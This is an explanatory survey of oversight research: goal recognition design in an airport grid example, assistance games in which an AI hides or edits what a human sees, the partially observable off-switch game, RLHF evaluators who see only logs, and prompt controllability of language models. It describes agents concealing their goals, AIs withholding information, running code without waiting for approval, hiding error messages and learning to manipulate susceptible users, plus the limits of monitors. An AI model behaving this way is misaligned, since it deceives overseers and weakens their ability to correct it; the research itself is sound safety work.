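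Worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) is the largest number of steps an agent can take before overseers can be certain of its goal, so a lower WCD is better for them. To calculate it, the designer lists the possible goals and the plans an agent might follow to reach each one. A path is non-distinctive if it could be the beginning of plans for two different goals, and the WCD is the length of the longest such path. If actions have different costs, the designer adds up costs instead of counting steps. When sensors are imperfect, a path is also non-distinctive if the readings it produces could have come from an agent with a different goal.

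Their example is an airport hall, which we can draw as a five-by-five grid. Passengers enter at the middle of the bottom row and walk to the domestic gates in the top left corner or the international gates in the top right. Each corner is four steps up and two across, so the shortest routes take six steps, and there are 15 of them to each corner. A passenger who goes straight up doesn't reveal which gates they are heading for until they turn left or right, so the WCD is 4. Cameras in every cell would not reduce it, because passengers to both sets of gates can take the same first four steps.

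A single barrier directly in front of the entrance reduces the WCD to 0. Passengers now have to step left or right immediately, and anyone taking a shortest route will step towards their own gate. The barrier doesn't lengthen the shortest route to either gate.

This works only if passengers never waste a step. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) also considers agents that may waste up to two steps. Such an agent can take eight steps, so it can take six to the middle of the top row and still reach either gate in two more. The WCD is therefore 6. The single barrier doesn't change this, because the agent can use its two spare steps to go around it by stepping left, up and right again.

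Three barriers bring the measure back to 0. If they stand side by side across the entrance, an agent that steps left has to continue to the left wall before it can go up, and would then need ten steps to reach the international gates. This assumes agents don't retrace their steps. An agent that could step left and then back would hide its goal for two steps.

| Barriers | Shortest routes left to each gate | WCD with no wasted steps | WCD with up to two wasted steps |
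|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 4 | 6 |
| one | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| three | 1 | 0 | 0 (2 with retracing) |

As the second column shows, the three barriers reduce the passengers' choice of shortest routes from 15 to one, even though every gate is still six steps away.

A condition on an action can restrict agents less than a ban. Keren and colleagues suggest requiring domestic passengers to collect a key in the bottom left corner on the way to their gate. On the shortest routes, domestic passengers then have to start by going left, while international passengers start by going up or right, so the WCD is 0. Domestic passengers have only one shortest route left, but international passengers keep all 15, for a total of 16 routes, compared with 10 under the single barrier.

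### What sensors can and cannot add

Sensor refinement makes the readings more specific without restricting the agent's actions. It might give an action its own reading instead of one shared with other actions, or make a previously invisible action visible. Suppose the airport has the single barrier but no sensor in the cell to the right of the entrance. A passenger can then take one unseen step to the right before revealing a goal, so the WCD is 1. Adding a sensor in that cell reduces the WCD to 0.

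Keren and colleagues prove that sensor refinement never increases the worst-case distinctiveness (WCD), the maximum number of steps an agent can take before its goal becomes clear. They also show that sensors can't lower the WCD below its value when every action is visible. To lower it further, overseers have to change what the agent can do.

Removing actions doesn't carry the same guarantee. It can harm the overseers because agents look for the shortest route that remains, whereas in linear systems, taking a hidden actuator away from the AI never does. If barriers or rules forced all passengers in the airport through the cell to the right of the entrance, the domestic route would take eight steps instead of six, and the WCD would rise from 4 to 5. Keren and colleagues prove that removal cannot create new ambiguous paths as long as it doesn't raise the maximum cost an agent is allowed for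 reaching any goal.

A designer can also remove actions to hide an agent's goal. In the same five-by-five grid, Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, found four removals that force the agent to take four steps that reveal nothing about its goal. Restricting an AI's options therefore does not always make it easier to read, because the effect depends on which options remain.

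In some environments, overseers need both to restrict the AI's actions and to add sensors. Keren and colleagues describe a robot that stacks blocks in one of two arrangements. Its observers can hear that it is acting but can't tell which block it moves. The WCD is 3 at first, and a sensor on one block reduces it to 1. If the robot's gripper is also restricted so that it can open wider but never close, the robot has to lift the block with the sensor first for one of the goals, and the WCD falls to 0. The designers could not ban the robot from moving a block, because that would make one of the goals impossible to reach.

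### Experiments with both remedies

Keren and colleagues compared the remedies on planning problems from eight domains. They allowed up to four changes and required the shortest plan for each goal to stay the same length. The agents always took a shortest plan. In the version of the experiment shown below, some actions produced no sensor reading, and others produced the same reading as each other. Each cell gives the share of problems in which the WCD fell, followed by the average reduction.

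| Domain | Removing actions | Refining sensors |
|---|---|---|
| grid navigation | 22%, 1.54 | 67%, 2.11 |
| IPC-Grid+ (a second grid domain) | 31%, 0.61 | 73%, 3.20 |
| arranging blocks | 80%, 0.45 | 85%, 1.79 |
| logistics | 24%, 3.51 | 41%, 3.82 |
| intrusion detection | 0%, 0 | 74%, 1.90 |
| depots | 10%, 0.11 | 61%, 1.92 |
| campus | 17%, 0.82 | 65%, 2.10 |
| space station maintenance | 0%, 0 | 15%, 9.50 |

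Refining sensors did better than removing actions in every domain, on both measures. Making every action visible left no sensors to refine, but removing actions still lowered the worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) in six of the eight domains.

These results don't establish which remedy is less burdensome. The experiments counted each change as one unit, so they gave a new sensor the same weight as a ban on an action. They also measured the burden on the agent only by the length of its shortest plan, which wouldn't reflect the loss of 14 out of 15 routes in the airport.

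Goals are harder to recognize when actions have random outcomes. If passengers sometimes end up in a cell they weren't aiming for, a step to the right no longer proves that they want the international gates. In *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design*, Wayllace, Keren and colleagues therefore measure the largest expected cost an agent can incur before its goal becomes clear. Their observers can't see actions and can't tell some of the states apart.

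Across 40 problems, with one to three changes allowed, refining sensors lowered this measure in 78.9% of cases and removing actions lowered it in 56.8%. The largest reduction was from 79 to 38 with sensors and from 79 to 48 with removals. Combining the two did better than either alone in 15.8% of cases, and in 34.8% of the problems that finished with three changes. Wayllace and colleagues suggest that sensors did better because the observers' original sensors were so poor. They don't report how much the removals lengthened the agents' routes.

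Finding the best sensors also took more computation. With three changes allowed, 12 of the searches for actions to remove did not finish within two days, compared with 17 of the searches for sensors to add and 19 of the searches for a combination of the two.

The ranking reverses when agents may act suboptimally. Wayllace (2021), in *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design*, repeated the comparison with agents that could take one or two suboptimal actions, again with imperfect sensors:

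| Suboptimal actions | Problems for which the program could compute the measure | Changes allowed | Improved by removing actions | Improved by refining sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 27 | 1 | 22 | 18 |
| one | 27 | 2 | 26 | 18 |
| two | 22 | 1 | 15 | 11 |
| two | 22 | 2 | 20 | 15 |

A likely reason is that refining sensors soon stopped helping. In 12 of the 27 problems with one suboptimal action, at most one refinement did as well as refining every sensor would. Only removing actions could reduce the remaining ambiguity, which came from the agents' freedom to take roundabout routes. In a five-by-five grid, for instance, three sensor refinements lowered the measure from 8.9 to 7.9, while removing three actions lowered it to 1.2.

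Sensors still worked better in some problems with optimal agents. In a 24-by-24 room, three removals left the measure at 18.1, but one sensor refinement lowered it to 13.8 and three lowered it to 12.3. Finding the three refinements took nearly 14 hours, compared with 22 minutes for the removals.

These results suggest that an AI's overseers should compare the current WCD with the value it would have if every action were visible. If the gap is large, better sensors are worth trying first, because they don't restrict the AI's actions. If the gap is small, even perfect sensors would barely lower the WCD.

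### Goals that are not on the list

Worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) depends on the designer's list of possible goals. A WCD of 0 means the agent's first step distinguishes the listed goals from one another, but an agent with an unlisted goal may look just like an agent with a listed one.

Suppose the designers forgot that the airport also has a staff door in the middle of the far wall. With the single barrier in place, someone heading for that door must first step left or right. After that one step, the overseers will conclude that this person is a passenger on the way to a gate.

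With the door added to the list, the barrier makes things worse. Without the barrier, the WCD for the three goals is 4, because someone going straight up could be heading for any of them. With it, a person can step left and then go up four times before turning towards the domestic gates or the door, so the WCD is 5. The barrier also lengthens the route to the door from four steps to six, so a designer who had listed the door and insisted on keeping every route as short as before would have rejected the barrier. Better sensors can't backfire this way, because refinement never increases the WCD for any list of goals, but overseers can't rely on them to identify goals missing from the list.

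### Agents that know someone is watching

The original model also assumes that the agent ignores the observer. The WCD partly allows for an agent that doesn't, because a worst case already covers an agent that deliberately picks the most ambiguous of the listed plans. A later survey by Keren, Gal and Karpas, also titled *Goal Recognition Design*, describes agents that conceal their goal by first following the best route to a different goal for as long as their budget for wasted steps allows. With four steps to waste in the airport, a domestic passenger can walk all the way to the international gates before turning back.

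The guarantee therefore depends on how much an AI will waste. An enforced limit is a safer guide to this than the AI's past behavior, as in the bank account example. If the airport closed the hall after six steps, every passenger who reached a gate would have to take a shortest route, and one barrier would be enough again.

According to the survey, an agent that wants privacy can also use the same calculation against its observers, to find the plan that keeps its goal ambiguous for longest. The survey also covers a game-theoretic model by Ang and colleagues, in which attackers choose actions that hide their targets and the observer changes the environment to expose them.

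Other extensions let the observer do more than watch:

- Bisson and colleagues change a feature of the environment to provoke an opponent into revealing its intentions. This requires knowing how the opponent would react.
- Mirsky and colleagues ask the agent questions, chosen for how much the answers should narrow down the goals.
- Shvo and McIlraith look for landmarks, which are facts that must become true in every plan for a particular goal. The observer checks the most distinctive landmark and rules out the goals that don't fit.
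- Keren and colleagues give selected information to agents that know only part of their environment, so that they choose more revealing routes.

These methods can reduce the need for permanent restrictions, but each depends on assumptions about the agent. Questioning an AI, for example, would be of little use if it could lie without the overseers noticing. The survey concludes that the relationship between agent and observer, which may be cooperative, indifferent or hostile, needs more study.

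Designers can also replace the assumption of efficient behavior with a model learned from data. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) recorded 200 people finding their way through six-by-six grids and trained a model to predict each move. On new participants, the model was right 84% of the time, compared with 71% for a model that assumed everyone took a shortest path.

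The researchers then redesigned 30 grids, with up to 20 changes, and tested them on another 200 participants. Designs based on the learned model made people's goals easier to infer from their early moves than designs based on the assumption that people take shortest paths. However, Kasumba and colleagues assume that behavior stays the same over time and that the observer sees everything. An AI that learned how its overseers had modeled it could deliberately change its behavior.

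In some of their simulations, the designer could also open blocked cells. This gives the agent more options but can make its goal easier to recognize. Suppose passengers to two gates share a corridor for ten steps and then take one more step to their own gate, so the WCD is 10. If the airport opens an eight-step side passage from the entrance to the domestic gate, efficient domestic passengers will take it and reveal their goal with their first step, so the WCD falls to 0. But a domestic passenger who is willing to waste three steps can still use the corridor and hide their goal for ten steps.

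## Would an AI that shares our goals ever reduce what we can observe?

An AI that shares its overseers' goals may still have a reason to hide information from them. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved that the best possible assistant sometimes has to hide information from the person it is helping, for that person's own benefit. An AI that wants something its overseers would forbid has a more obvious reason. In either case, how much the AI can hide depends on its actuators and on the overseers' sensors.

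### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and an AI receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The AI has to find out, for example by watching what the human chooses. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the idea to Fern and colleagues and, independently, to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Earlier analyses assumed that the human and the AI both see the whole state. In a partially observable assistance game, each receives only its own observations, which can depend on the other's actions. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything the human or AI following it has seen and done so far. An optimal policy pair is a human policy and an AI policy that together achieve the highest expected reward.

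An action by the AI is observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the state and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, but not the first from the second. A sharp photograph is more informative than a blurred copy because anyone can blur the sharp one. The two actions must have the same effects, which rules out ordinary trade-offs, so an AI that skips a report to finish urgent work isn't interfering.

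An AI that shares our goals often has good reason to keep us informed. Suppose it installs software on a remote machine, the installation works half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. If the AI leaves the machine's logging off, the user does best to skip the experiment, which earns 0. If it turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and earns 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that whenever the AI sees nothing that the human doesn't, at least one optimal pair of policies for the human and the AI involves no interference with what the human observes.

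### Hiding options to pass on what the AI knows

The situation changes when the AI has private information. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Only some versions are compatible with her other software. The AI knows which, but it can't send her a message and can only remove versions from the list.

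Suppose five versions are available and only one is compatible. With the full list, the user has a one in five chance of choosing correctly. If the AI removes the four that would fail, she is certain to choose the compatible one. In every optimal policy pair for this game, the AI takes interfering actions, and the user doesn't have to realize that it has edited the list.

This is consistent with the classic result in decision theory that information never has negative value to a single decision-maker, because she can always ignore it. That result compares signals from a source that doesn't choose what to send based on what it knows, whereas the AI does. If it removed the same four versions whether or not they were compatible, the shorter list would only contain less information. Because it removes them for being incompatible, the shorter list also conveys some of what the AI knows. A user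 who knows the AI's rule learns from the shorter list which version works and misses only which incompatible versions were available, so nobody could reconstruct either list from the other.

Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if the AI could have chosen its actions differently at some step, with the same effects and rewards, and given more information to a human who knew the policy. Removing incompatible versions is interference under the definition for actions but not under the one for policies.

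They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair with no interference at the level of policies. The proof starts with an optimal pair in which the AI's policy interferes and replaces that policy with the more informative one. The human can then degrade the signal herself and act as she did before, so the reward doesn't fall. The difficult part is showing that repeating this replacement eventually ends, since there may be an infinite sequence of policies, each more informative than the last.

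The stricter definition also covers physical actions. An AI that knows a door is locked could show this to the human by trying the handle in view. If it doesn't, it withholds information under this definition, even though it has hidden nothing.

If the AI can send the human unlimited messages, it never needs to take interfering actions to pass on what it knows. It can leave the list alone and tell the human which version to install. Emmons and colleagues doubt that messages would fully remove this reason to interfere in practice, because reading them takes time, and people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other.

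### Hiding facts to learn what someone wants

An AI may also interfere with what a user observes to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for GPUs or CPUs, and a little about which company made the CPUs. Both machines available today are built for CPUs, so her choice would reveal only her preference between manufacturers. Later, the AI will have to choose between GPU and CPU machines for her.

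The AI can make one of today's machines look like a graphics machine. If the human picks it, she gets an ordinary machine, as she would have anyway, and at worst it is the brand she likes less, but the AI learns her major preference. If she picks whichever machine looks best, misleading her is the AI's best response.

This is interference even at the level of policies. It is still consistent with the theorem, because the game has another optimal pair in which the AI shows her the truth and she signals her preference by choosing the first machine if she prefers graphics machines and the second if she doesn't. Few people would do this without agreeing on it in advance. If she and the AI could exchange messages, neither trick would be needed, because the AI could just ask. But Emmons and colleagues point out that asking before each of many decisions would be a burden.

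### Hiding detail from someone who makes mistakes

The last incentive doesn't require either side to have private information. A user has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The AI can show her the full manual, which gives the better setting and how much better it is, or a summary that gives only the better setting.

Emmons and colleagues assume that the human is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. She picks the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in expected value and β measures how reliable she is. Suppose β = 1. With the summary, she chooses between expected values of 4 and 0, picks correctly 98.2% of the time, and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she picks correctly 99.9% of the time when the better setting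 is worth 7, but only 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1, and earns 3.86 on average. An AI that maximizes her reward will therefore withhold the manual.

The gain is small and depends on how the user's mistakes are modeled. In this model, she gets careless when she knows her choice hardly matters, and the summary helps by keeping her from learning that this is sometimes the case. People who make mistakes for other reasons might do better with the manual. Emmons and colleagues attribute the gain to people being more likely to misread a long manual, but their calculation doesn't include length.

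### How much hiding is worthwhile

Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off by simulating a choice among five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees only the first attribute. The AI sees the second attribute for some products, and may hide products before the human chooses. It hides those with the lowest second attribute, treating any value it can't see as 0.5.

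When the AI had no private information, each additional product it hid lowered the average reward over 30,000 trials. The more second attributes it could see, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a point. When the human chose almost at random and the AI saw two of the five attributes, the AI did best by hiding four products, effectively making the choice itself.

If the human always picks the best product she can see, the averages can be worked out exactly:

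| Products hidden | AI sees no second attributes | AI sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

A person who saw both attributes of every product would average 1.48. Hiding products therefore gives the person just over half the gain they would get if the AI told them what it knows.

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the game and the AI's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. Interference may leave her less certain, but the things she gives a 70% probability are true 70% of the time. If the AI's policy changes between rounds, she also needs to know how it changes. If she can only guess the policy, her beliefs are calibrated as long as her guess is. A calibrated human can still be poorly informed. For example, the user whose machine keeps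 no log is perfectly calibrated when she gives the installation a 50% chance of having worked.

### Whether an AI will let people switch it off

Private information also affects an AI's steerability. In the off-switch game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an AI can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a human to either approve the action or switch the AI off. If the human is rational and knows everything the AI knows, the AI never does worse by waiting.

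*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each party private observations while keeping the shared reward. In one of its examples, an AI has code that would delete files on a user's computer. The code is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the AI can see which. The computer is equally likely to run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system. The table gives the reward for running the code, and the reward for not running it is 0.

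| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version. If it is 1, running the code loses on average with either type, so she refuses. If it is 2, she approves. The AI does best by always waiting, and the average reward is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose she can see the full version number. She refuses on 1.0, where type B would cost 5, and approves on 1.1 and 2.0. These decisions are good for type B, but for type A the first two are wrong. If the AI waits with type A, the three versions earn 0, −2 and 3, for a total of 1. If it runs the code without asking, they earn 1, −2 and 3, for a total of 2. In the optimal policy pair, the AI therefore waits only with type B. Giving the user better information raises the average reward to (2 + 6)/6 = 4/3 and halves how often the AI defers to her.

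Giving the AI less information can have the same effect. In another example, the AI may try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code. Only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the six cases are equally likely:

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An AI that can tell all three levels apart acts alone when there are many bugs, since fixing them helps either programmer. Otherwise it waits, and novices approve while experts refuse, so the average reward is 11/6. If the AI can't distinguish "some" from "many", it does best to act alone in both cases. It then waits a third of the time instead of two thirds, and the average reward falls to 10/6.

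If the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, at least one optimal pair of policies has the AI always wait. If the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to wait. Giving either party more information never lowers the best reward they can achieve together, but between these two extremes it can make the AI wait more or less, because the human can also learn something from the AI's waiting. In the first example, a user who knows the AI's policy can infer from its waiting that the code is type B.

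If the AI can report everything it has observed, it can safely wait every time. Garber and colleagues argue that a communication channel too narrow for this can make the AI wait less. In the example they use to prove this, always waiting is equally good, but slightly increasing one payoff breaks the tie in favor of their conclusion.

The results about information don't depend on sophisticated signaling either, since they still hold when the human ignores the AI's choice to wait. In that case, giving her more information can even lower the reward, so the AI could have a reason to keep her less informed.

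Garber and colleagues argue that people may have reason to object even to an AI that defers less only when this raises the human's reward, because the reward in such a model may not capture everything the human cares about. An AI that runs type A code without asking also runs it on version 1.1, where the code does damage and the user can no longer stop it. They leave open how often games like these arise in practice, but the examples show that overseers can't assume better sensors will make an AI more willing to wait for them.

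### Training on feedback from people who see only part

Before this work on ideal assistants, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train an AI on the judgments of people with a limited view, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare samples of an AI's behavior, and training makes the behavior they prefer more likely. If they see only part of what happened, training rewards whatever looks best to them.

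In their main example, an AI can leave a computer alone, try to install some software, or try to install it while suppressing error messages. The evaluator sees only the log. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a probability q that an installation failed and the AI hid the error, and otherwise that the AI did nothing. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, a success is worth 4, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. To the evaluator, an empty log is then worth −6q:

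| AI's behavior | True value | Apparent value if q = 0.1 | Apparent value if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the computer alone | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| install, show errors | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| install, hide errors | −1 | 1.7 | −0.7 |

A trusting evaluator trains the AI to hide errors, which is the worst option. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the AI looks better because people overestimate it more. A suspicious evaluator trains the AI to attempt a risky installation in full view, although leaving the computer alone would have been better. Their term for this is overjustification, where the AI sacrifices real value so that people underestimate it less.

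They prove that when the observations are a fixed function of the state, at least one of these failures occurs whenever training selects a worse policy over the best one. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. If a worse policy looks better than the best one, this difference must be larger for the worse policy, so its overestimate must be higher or its underestimate lower.

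Developers might try to correct for what the evaluator couldn't see, but even if they knew exactly what she believes on seeing each log, her feedback might not reveal her values. Her beliefs can be written as a matrix B and the true values of all possible histories as a vector G. Her choices depend only on BG, so her feedback stays the same if we add to G any vector in the kernel of B, the set of vectors that B sends to zero. A sensor matrix sends unobservable states to zero in the same way. Her feedback leaves G ambiguous only by the vectors in this kernel that could arise from some reward on individual states. In the installation example, a success gives the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so developers can't tell from her feedback whether she values those two outcomes differently.

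In four small tests, correcting for the evaluator's beliefs produced the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback hadn't determined the evaluator's values. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replaced beliefs about whole histories with beliefs about a few features that people care about, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. They show that the ambiguity about people's values disappears if the beliefs people form across all observations span the combinations of features that can occur. Their paper is purely theoretical.

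Experiments with language models have given mixed support. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to target those users and behaved properly with the rest.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training made models better at convincing people who had three to ten minutes to check an answer, but no better at being right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since weakened that evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that in the task where models answered questions about a story, the stories had been cut so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained the answer. The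 model that assigned the rewards hadn't seen the stories.

With the full stories restored and a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. Cutting the stories again while keeping the other changes left accuracy close to chance, but it didn't fall during training. A limited view therefore prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, but didn't by itself reproduce the original effect. The ICLR blog post covers only one of the original settings and doesn't repeat the tests on people. It accepts that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

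In a more recent approach, described in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an AI together with a monitor that reads the complete record of its actions and earns a reward for exposing deception. A separate verifier checks each accusation before the AI is penalized. They prove that honest behavior is the only equilibrium if the verifier's errors are small enough and the penalties outweigh what the AI could gain by deceiving. In tests on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, their method reduced deception by 26% more than the best alternative in a role-playing task. The approach assumes that the monitor's record is complete, so it wouldn't help if the AI could act outside the record or alter it.

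### Shared goals and known policies in real systems

An AI trained on feedback from evaluators who see only part of what happens aims to look good to them and doesn't share their goals, even if its developers intended it to. A user who receives a shortened list of versions can't tell whether the AI removed the ones that would fail or the ones it didn't want her to use.

Overseers would not need to tell these cases apart if they required the AI to leave the original information in place and give its advice separately. If the AI shares their goals, and they can read and understand its messages without effort, the theorem about communication implies that this rule leaves them no worse off. But it would prevent a less trustworthy AI from disguising concealment as help. If a user makes more mistakes when she has more detail, the AI could show her the summary first and keep the manual available.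 Emmons and colleagues similarly suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

The assumption that people know the AI's policy is harder to satisfy. Lang and colleagues show that if evaluators knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal, so training would not favor deception. They call this case unrealistic. Training also makes evaluators' knowledge out of date. An evaluator who thinks that one empty log in ten hides a failure may be right when training begins. But because she trusts empty logs, training then teaches the AI to hide every failure, until every empty log hides one. To stay calibrated, she would have to revise her beliefs as quickly as training changes the AI.

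The AI also needs to understand the human's policy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an AI should infer from a single human action depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done in other circumstances. The user who picks the first machine might like its processors or might be using her choice as a coded answer. The two may be able to reach a shared understanding through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn nearly optimal policies over repeated rounds, in a model where the human acts on her private knowledge and the assistant responds.

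Finding an optimal policy pair is intractable in general, so real assistants will at best approximate one. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help a partner build in the game Minecraft, where it had to infer what the partner wanted to build. A standard training method produced an assistant that gave no help, while a method based on planning ahead worked. The assistant trained with a model of a human as its partner, so its understanding of people could be no better than that model. Emmons and colleagues note that this kind of difficulty doesn't necessarily prevent interference. It may be hard for an AI to check whether software is compatible, but deciding what to remove from the list is easy after that.

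Garber and colleagues also assume that asking the human takes no time or effort and that the game lasts a single round. If each question takes the overseers' time, even an AI that shares their goals has a further reason to act without asking.

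## What has been shown about steering and observing language models?

Language models also have inputs, outputs and a hidden state, so researchers can ask which outputs a prompt can produce and how much a reader can infer about the hidden state from the model's text. In most of this work, people supply the inputs and the model is the system being controlled. The results therefore concern how well people can steer an AI, not how much the AI can influence its environment.

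### State, input and output in a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and uses the result to choose the next token. Engineers call the numbers inside the layers activations. *Controllable AI* divides this process into four systems, each of which evolves along its own axis:

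| Axis | One step | State | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| token | moving to the next token in the text | what remains of an earlier token | a description of that token, called its key | how much the earlier token counts now |
| depth | one layer | the activations | a correction added to the activations | a feature that a sensor reads from them, such as sentiment |
| generation | one new token | the text so far | a change to the rule that picks the next token | a feature of the unfinished text, such as toxicity |
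| interaction | one exchange with a user or with software | the context, meaning everything exchanged so far | a new prompt or other intervention | a feature of the model's latest action |

Each system runs inside the one below it in the table. A 32-layer model writing a 200-token reply takes one step on the interaction axis, 200 on the generation axis and 6,400 on the depth axis.

Engineers who have the model's weights can read and change the activations directly, which control theorists call state feedback. *Controllable AI* describes a method in which a sensor computes a weighted sum of the activations. If the sum is outside a chosen range, a controller makes the smallest correction to the activations that brings it within range. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and 1, and the sensor multiplies them by 3 and 4. The sum is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If the upper limit is 5, the smallest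 sufficient correction subtracts 0.6 from the first activation and 0.8 from the second, which leaves 1.4 and 0.2 and a sum of 5.

Researchers have used this method to make Llama-3-8B's text less negative without making it less natural, and to slow down a simulated robot without lowering its success rate. In both cases, people can steer the model better because they can observe it better. The method works only for features that a weighted sum of activations can reveal, which may not include every feature overseers care about.

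The interaction axis doesn't allow state feedback. Its equations are

a(n) = Φ(c(n))

c(n+1) = ψ(c(n), a(n), ι(n))

ζ(n) = Γ(a(n)).

The model Φ turns the context c into an action a, such as a message or a command. The rule ψ combines this action with the person's intervention ι and the response of the outside world to give the next context. The person sees only ζ, a feature of the action. Because ψ depends on the outside world, nobody has a formula for it, and the person can't read or change the state it carries. For example, when an assistant books a flight, it changes the airline's records, but the traveler sees only a confirmation. She can reply to the confirmation, but she can't inspect or edit the records. Control theorists call this output feedback, because the controller has only outputs to work from. The feedback also comes late, because the model finishes its action before the person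 can respond.

The same equations describe an AI's influence if a(n) is the input and the outside world is the plant. *Controllable AI* describes a human trying to control the model in conversation, but makes this switch for software agents, where the model tries to observe and control databases and other services.

### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked how often a short prompt could make a model produce a chosen token. They took passages from Wikipedia, put up to ten tokens of their own in front, and used automated search to find tokens that made the target the model's most likely continuation. They tested three models that were current at the time, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b:

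| Target | Share reached with at most ten tokens |
|---|---|
| the token that actually came next in the passage | over 97% |
| one of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | at least 85% |
| a token chosen evenly from the most to the least likely | 46% (Falcon-7b) |

The result in the first row comes from 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens. A prompt of four tokens or fewer was enough to turn some of the tokens a model had ranked least likely into its most likely next token. So the probability of an output without a prompt is a poor guide to whether someone can make the model produce it.

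These percentages are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that work. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on what a prompt can do in self-attention, the part of a layer in which tokens exchange information. No prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output if the given passage alone would produce an output whose component perpendicular to the desired one is larger than kγ. The number γ depends on the layer's weights, the passage and the maximum size of the prompt's token representations. For instance, if the perpendicular component is 1.5 and γ is 0.2, seven tokens are too few, and eight may or may not be enough. The theorem covers only a single self-attention step, and a full model has many.

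Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extended the question from single tokens to whole dialogues. They choose a measurable feature of the model's replies, such as formality, and divide its range into N bins. They then sample m dialogues with different user inputs and record which bins the replies fall into. If a bin has a probability of at least p, the chance that all m samples miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any such bin is at most N times that, so m samples are enough to find them all with confidence 1 − δ if

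m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

The theorem also requires m to be at least N. With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the method takes 104 dialogues. It requires no knowledge of how the model works, so it suits models that outsiders can only query.

Controllability requires that users can reach a value from every opening prompt. A single awkward opening could rule out every value, so the researchers accept values that users can reach from most openings. To find the values reachable from at least 90% of openings, with an error and a failure probability of 5% each, they need 57 openings with 104 dialogues per opening, or 5,928 dialogues in total.

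*Controllable AI* reports a test in which users gave Gemma3-4B feedback over five turns to adjust the formality of its text. The range they could reach from 90% of openings covered barely half the formality scale. Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and varies with the model and the task, so developers should measure it rather than assume it.

The two methods measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the high percentages that Bhargava and colleagues found. Sampling leaves out any output with a probability below p. If one prompt in 10,000 produced a certain output, 104 samples would miss it about 99% of the time, while a targeted search might find it. A developer can therefore use a sampling test to learn what ordinary users can achieve, but not to rule out what a determined attacker might achieve.

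Later work also examines the models' internals. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) divides steering methods into prompt optimization, weight editing and activation interventions. It also describes efforts to analyze language models in state-space form, which Kalman's tests require.

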